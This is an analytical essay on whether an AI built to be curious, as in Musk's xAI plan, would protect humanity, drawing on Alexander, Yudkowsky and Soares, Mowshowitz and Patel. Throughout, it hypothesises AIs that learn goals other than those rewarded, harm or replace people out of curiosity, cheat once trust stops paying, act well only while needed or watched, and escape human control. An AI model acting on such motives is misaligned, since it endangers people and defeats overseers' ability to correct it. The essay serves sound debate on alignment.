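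The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* describes an imaginary AI that Elon Musk rewards for every curious-seeming action and punishes for every incurious one. After many rounds of training, it uncovers hidden Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity. But it may have learned to want something odd, such as knowing the position of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on the ones that interest humans. A person who loved discovery might go to Guatemala too, so no one could tell from the expedition which motive the AI had. The example shows only that the rewards allow such a mismatch, not how likely one is.

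A curiosity bonus rewards a system for prediction error, but programmers can also count that error against an answer, so the measurement itself isn't a preference for novelty. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes using the same kind of error to steer a language model away from unfamiliar answers.

Better evidence would come from the test in which an agent can give something up for information it can't use. Researchers could train one model with a bonus and another without it, then see whether the first gives up more for useless facts. Dai and colleagues measured accuracy, confidence and the variety of the model's answers, which don't show whether the model came to value discovery.

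### Could an AI come to love discovery?

An AI might come to value curiosity for its own sake because training gave it that value, because a useful habit became a goal in itself, or because it chose to adopt the value. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss all three possibilities in the If Anyone Builds It supplement.

They accept that training might do it in some form, but they expect an AI's desires to be messy in a different way from human ones. This is a conjecture about what training produces, and they offer no experiment to support it.

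They also accept that a habit might outlast its purpose. They imagine an AI that likes code to use memory elegantly because this taste once served a goal the AI has since outgrown. A taste for investigating surprises could survive in the same way. But they think an AI that starts out with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a calculation of what information is worth. The drive would lead the AI to use some of its limited resources on things like useless puzzle games, so it could get more of whatever else it wants by calculating instead.

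That argument works for an AI that treats its curiosity only as a means to other goals. But an AI that has come to value discovery as an end would lose something by giving up the puzzles, so it has a reason to keep the drive, like the woman who would refuse a pill that removed her curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, where they limit the pressure towards efficiency to AIs that don't already prefer to investigate in an emotional way. The AI would also need to be able to change itself to remove the drive. Whether a drive lasts therefore depends partly on whether the AI has come to care about it, which their argument from efficiency doesn't establish.

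Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind without curiosity would not choose to adopt it. Suppose an AI wants only to fill the universe with as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. Someone tells it how delightful curiosity is and offers to rebuild it so that it can feel this delight. The AI correctly predicts that it would then be happy and never want to change back. But it also predicts that its future self would spend resources on happiness that could have gone into cubes, so it declines.

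The example is easier to accept in reverse. If an alien offered you a pill that would make you care only about titanium cubes, your future self would beg not to be changed back, since changing back would mean fewer cubes. You still wouldn't take the pill, because you judge the offer by what you care about now.

Even an AI that wanted pleasant feelings would have no reason to tie them to discovery. If it already investigates whatever is worth investigating, an urge to do so would only add pleasure to something it does anyway, like a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. It could instead choose to enjoy something closer to its present tastes, or set its happiness to the maximum and leave it there.

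Of the three answers, this one has the most complete argument, but it assumes that the AI judges changes to itself by its current goals and is already good at estimating the value of information. An AI that was bad at such estimates might do better with an urge to investigate, just as someone who never gets round to exercising might benefit from a pill that made running fun. It would want the change to be reversible, because its future self might refuse to give up the urge.

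Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely get the benefits of curiosity through calculation, though they don't consider this guaranteed. They are more confident that AIs won't care about human-like curiosity, which they call "quaint" and inefficient.

### How many ways are there to succeed?

Their confidence comes from a broader argument that an AI could perform well in training in an enormous number of ways, few of which resemble the human way. They think human feelings have a particular history. Pain, for example, probably began as a reflex that pulled a limb away from damage, and evolution gradually turned it into a general signal not to repeat an action. An AI that chose plans by their expected score could learn from its failures just by changing its predictions, without anything feeling bad.

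Soares put a rough number on the argument when he explained a remark from his December 2023 conversation with Ronny Fernandez, who had become less sure of the argument after talking to one of its critics. Soares could see at least 33 or so "knobs", each with about ten settings, that would all have to be set correctly for an AI to do something valuable with the stars. If the settings were independent and equally likely, the chance of getting them all right would be one in $10^{33}$. Soares said he would never bet at such odds, because the knobs may be correlated and people will try to set them correctly. The number concerns human values as a whole, and a match on curiosity alone would presumably depend on far fewer knobs.

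One commenter replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. There are more tricks for predicting text well than tricks that are also useful to people, yet GPT-3 was useful. This is a good objection to merely counting the possibilities, since training finds some solutions much more easily than others. Another commenter argued that training on language narrows the options by pushing a model towards human concepts and ways of thinking, but shared Soares's intuition that an AI trained by reinforcement learning was unlikely to end up with human values.

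Soares accepts part of this. He said the relevant question is how much more information it would take to specify human values given the training data, so he already expects the data to narrow the possibilities. The disagreement is over how much the data narrows an AI's possible motives. Human writing is full of curious people, but a model can learn to predict them without being motivated by curiosity, just as Soares said of fear. Still, a model that imitates curious people well enough to act like them on long tasks must have something that makes it pursue the right questions, and this could resemble a human drive.

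Experiments by Engländer and colleagues are evidence that training on human text doesn't automatically give a model human curiosity. Their agents, built on models trained on such text, mostly ignored the planted solutions, though a person would probably have looked at them. But this result only describes the agents' behavior, so it can't show what they valued.

A third commenter suggested testing the argument by training many different models and checking whether they behave alike in new situations. Radical differences would mean that there are many ways of doing well in training, while similar behavior would suggest that there may be only a few. But models trained on the same text could resemble one another without resembling people, so the test needs a human comparison. Researchers could offer each model the kind of choice that Bennett's participants faced, with one option that would actually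 hurt the model's performance on its task.

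## Whether a curious AI would protect people

People who infer that an AI must be curious often also conclude that it would keep humans around because there is so much to find out about us. In a footnote to *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares answered that an AI with a curiosity drive would have better and more efficient ways to satisfy it than keeping people around. He called the matter a digression and did not pursue it. His answer would still apply even if he were wrong in guessing that real AIs will lack such a drive.

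He and Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another part of their book's online supplement. An AI that found people interesting would probably still have more interesting uses for the matter and energy people take up. It might build other minds to study, and for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds it could build wouldn't be human. If it did find something like humans more fascinating than anything else, they expect the outcome would be horrible.

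### Musk's plan

The best-known defender of the hope that a curious AI would protect people is Elon Musk, who launched the AI company xAI in 2023. In a talk on Twitter that July, which Rachel Shin reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (2023), he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking." He theorized that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity," and thought that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system are probably less interesting than humanity.

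He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI with a moral code would be easy to flip into its opposite. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied within days that if such flips happen, curiosity could flip too, producing an AI that preferred boring things and replaced our cities with moon dust.

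Musk wants to build curiosity into AI. He doesn't assume that it comes with intelligence, which is the inference Soares attacks. His critics dispute whether he can build it in and what it would lead to.

Musk gave much the same reasoning in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He loves Mars but called it "kind of boring" next to Earth, because it has only rocks. He now tied the argument to xAI's mission of understanding the universe. An AI with that mission has to exist and be curious, he said, and a curious AI will want to see where humanity goes.

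He also expects humans to end up with less than 1 per cent of all intelligence, and he thinks it would be foolish to assume that anyone could control the rest. He said his aim was to spread consciousness and intelligence of many types, with humans "along for the ride." In a conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast that October, he compared humans' likely position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve. According to an edited Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he said that a curious system would see human civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution.

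The argument needs three things to be true:

1. Developers can make an AI curious in the way they intend.
2. The AI will find people interesting, and will go on doing so once it understands them.
3. Its interest will lead it to protect people.

Musk told Patel that "these things are only probabilities." If each of the three steps had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given the steps before it, the chance of all three holding would be about 34 per cent. Musk answers that trying is better than not trying. That is a fair defence if the alternative is to build the same AI without considering its values, but Alexander compares the plan with building an AI that follows orders.

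### Building curiosity in

Alexander's imaginary explorer of Mayan cities could become dangerous once it was powerful. If it had really learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, it might destroy the solar system, since it could be certain of every fact about an empty one. An AI that was curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, because children would make the world more complicated. And if it measured interest by complexity, it might replace people with random noise, which is more complex than we are. Alexander admits that this last case is exaggerated, but it is the same problem as the noisy television on a much larger scale.

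Musk proposes to avoid such mistakes by looking inside the AI. He told Patel that xAI is working on "debuggers" that would trace an error, or an attempt to deceive, to the stage of training that caused it. He also wants to train AIs by testing their inventions against the laws of physics, which nobody can fool. Patel objected that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had done. Such a test also wouldn't show whether the AI loved discovery or only wanted its invention to work. Patel made a similar point about truth-seeking, mentioning physicists who made real discoveries for the Nazis and the Soviets. Musk replied that people stuck in a system do their physics within it. This explains why the physicists worked for those governments, but it doesn't make truth-seeking any safer.

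Musk could give a better answer. Language models have already learned the human idea of curiosity from what people write, so developers might be able to point a model at that idea instead of defining it with a formula. Alexander thinks this approach suits language models surprisingly well when the idea is morality, though he wouldn't start with morality because he expects developers to get it wrong. But if developers could reliably point an AI at the human idea of curiosity, they could presumably do the same with kindness, and then they would have little need to rely on curiosity to protect people.

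Musk could object that this brings back the question of whose morality to use, but curiosity raises the same question. A child may love dinosaurs and be bored by his history homework, while his sister finds dinosaurs dull. Someone has to decide which facts the AI should care about, and that choice determines whether it cares about people at all.

Alexander grants that giving an AI any particular goal is as hard for everyone else as it is for Musk. He prefers obedience because it lets people correct mistakes. Musk could order an obedient AI to be curious, and if it started vivisecting people, he could tell it to stop. Musk would answer that nobody will be able to give orders to something so much more intelligent than we are. If Musk is right, Alexander's safeguard fails for the most powerful machines, but developers would also be unable to correct an AI whose curiosity had gone wrong.

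### Whether people stay interesting

Musk supports the claim that people are interesting by comparing us with rocks. Write $I(x)$ for how interesting an AI finds $x$ as a use of some fixed amount of matter and energy. Musk's comparison shows that

$$I(\text{people}) > I(\text{rocks}),$$

but an AI that wanted its surroundings to be as interesting as possible would keep people in that space only if

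$$I(\text{people}) \geq I(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ it could put there instead.}$$

Patel objected to Musk that humans are "not as interesting as the thing [an AI] could turn us into." Musk answered that robots would be dull because they would be identical copies. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked why an AI that cared about variety wouldn't make its robots different from one another. Alexander had raised the same problem earlier, imagining that after an AI had studied humans for a thousand years, lizard-people might start to sound more interesting.

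Musk's stronger reply is that keeping people would take very few resources. He told Patel that eliminating humanity would yield a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, and the AI would lose the information associated with us. This reply works even if we aren't the most interesting thing possible. An AI with a galaxy full of varied robots might learn almost nothing from one more kind, so it could learn more by leaving one planet to a species it didn't design. Patel conceded that an AI might make a million varieties of robot and also keep humans on Earth.

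But the AI could keep the information without keeping people alive. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, dispose of the originals and run simulations, most of them crude. These might need no more detail than the game SimCity, whose citizens have little more than preferences about traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise imagine an AI that keeps our brains in amber or a digital record of how our atoms were arranged. In the most plausible story they know of in which humanity goes on living, distant aliens buy a copy of that record and run digital humans for their own purposes, an outcome Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider happy.

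Musk's side can reply that a record of humanity today doesn't contain its future. If human history is too sensitive to small events to be predicted by a simulation that uses little computing power, the AI would have to let it happen in order to see it. This is probably the best case for keeping real people, but it requires the AI to be curious about our actual future in detail. If it only wanted to know the general principles of how intelligent creatures behave, it could learn them from simulations that differ from us in many ways.

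To protect people, a curious AI also has to want new questions to keep arising. Mowshowitz points out that Musk moves between two goals, understanding the universe and seeing interesting things happen in it. An AI with the first goal wants its questions answered, and the easiest way to settle where humanity will go is to make sure it goes nowhere. Only the second goal gives an AI a reason to keep the future uncertain, but it might then arrange our lives to be as interesting to itself as possible, which could be very unpleasant for us.

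Even an AI with the right sort of interest might focus on the wrong part of us. Alexander imagines that the most complex and unpredictable thing about humans is how our fingerprints form. In this scenario, the AI grows a trillion fingers in vats and feeds us nutrient sludge because it finds our food culture boring.

### From interest to protection

Alexander writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly as a result. He adds that scientists have sometimes built colonies of extremely happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown in closed containers. A curious AI might treat people the same way, or let half of us flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

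Musk's chimpanzees are the natural counterexample. He told Patel that humans could exterminate them all but have set up protected zones for them instead. Curiosity can be a reason to leave animals alone, because a biologist who wants to know how wild chimpanzees live will learn less if she keeps interfering. An AI that wanted to see what humanity would do by itself would have the same reason not to interfere.

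But the rats and the chimpanzees are both examples of how the same curious species, humans, treats other animals. Whether a scientist watches an animal from a distance or puts it in a tank depends on her question and on what she is willing to do to the animal to answer it. Curiosity gives her the question, but her sympathy for the animal, or a law that came from other people's sympathy, rules out some ways of answering it. Patel also observed that people who want to understand the universe aren't trying to expand the territory of chimpanzees, so the comparison doesn't support Musk's hope for a growing human civilisation.

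Musk seems to feel that curiosity alone isn't enough. He said he would remind Grok, xAI's model, of who its "daddy" is and tell it not to forget to expand human consciousness. Mowshowitz called this "profoundly unserious," but the joke contains a reasonable idea, which is to give the AI some concern for people as well. That concern, rather than curiosity, would then protect people, and it would have to be strong enough to outweigh curiosity when the two conflicted.

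Byrnes described such a conflict in a discussion of Soares's views. In his example, he is trapped in a burning house, and an AI outside feels torn about whether to save him because it cares about his welfare but is also very curious about how people behave when they're on fire. If it values his survival at 10 and the chance to watch at 12, it watches instead of saving him. Byrnes concluded that a curiosity drive makes an AI less safe, because the AI might satisfy the drive at the expense of things people care about.

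The example doesn't show that every curious AI is dangerous. Firefighters can be curious about fires and still rescue people, because they value a life far more than watching a fire. An AI with the same priorities would also go in to save Byrnes. But it would do so just as surely without a curiosity drive, looking for the stairs only because it needed to reach him.

Musk has since given another reason for keeping people, one that doesn't depend on curiosity. According to Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* (2026), he argued on a podcast published on 1 December 2026 that humanity should be preserved as a possible safeguard because superintelligent digital systems have vulnerabilities. An AI that shared this view would protect us, perhaps very carefully, but only until it had fixed those vulnerabilities or built a better backup.

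### Kindness and revenge

An AI that protects people because they are useful acts kindly without being kind. A commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* extended Soares's point to revenge. People have drives that make them threaten and retaliate, and some care about punishment for its own sake. A mind without any of this might still make threats, because other agents give in to them. The commenter thought kindness might work the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares use similar reasoning in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* to reject the argument that AIs will value fairness because cheats get a bad reputation and miss out on trade. The risk of a bad reputation gives an AI a reason to deal fairly while it needs trading partners, but doesn't make it care about fairness.

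An AI that values people's trust only for its benefits may cheat them when it expects few further deals. Suppose trust is worth 10 to the AI in each deal, and after each deal there is a 90 per cent chance of another. It can expect nine more deals, worth 90 in all, so it will turn down an offer of 50 to cheat if cheating would end the relationship. If the chance of another deal falls to 50 per cent, it can expect only one more, worth 10, and will take the 50, whereas an AI that cared enough about the people it dealt with would refuse in both cases.

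The two AIs therefore behave alike as long as they need us. They could start to behave differently when a relationship is about to end, when nobody can find out what happened, or when one side no longer has anything the other wants. The last of these seems likely in the future Musk describes, where humans have less than 1 per cent of all intelligence and no control over the rest. Years of earlier good behaviour would be weak evidence about what the AI would do then.

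We can benefit if an AI lacks the desire for revenge. A vengeful person may ruin himself to punish someone long after it could do any good, while an AI that punishes only to deter will stop when there is nobody left to deter. But its threats may be harder to believe for the same reason. Punishing someone uses resources and can't undo the harm, so an enemy who knows that the AI isn't vengeful might ignore its threats. A visible temper makes human threats believable. The AI would need a substitute, such as a reputation worth defending or a way to commit itself in advance to carrying out the threat.

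A binding commitment could also make kindness last. The same commenter imagined an agent that has no innate drive towards kindness but is kind without expecting favours or trying to manipulate anyone, perhaps because someone built the behaviour into it or because it took a magical vow it can't break. Such an agent would stay kind even after kindness stopped benefiting it. So an AI could be safe to live with even if it lacked the human motive for kindness, provided its behaviour didn't depend on the rewards. Its developers wouldn't have to make it feel sympathy, but they would have to make the commitment hold in situations they hadn't foreseen.

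Testers could look for kindness that doesn't depend on rewards in much the same way as they would look for a love of discovery. They could give an AI the chance to help someone at a small sacrifice to itself, when it can get nothing in return. But it is hard to make the AI believe that it can get nothing in return. If it suspects a test, it has reason to expect that helping will benefit it by earning people's trust.
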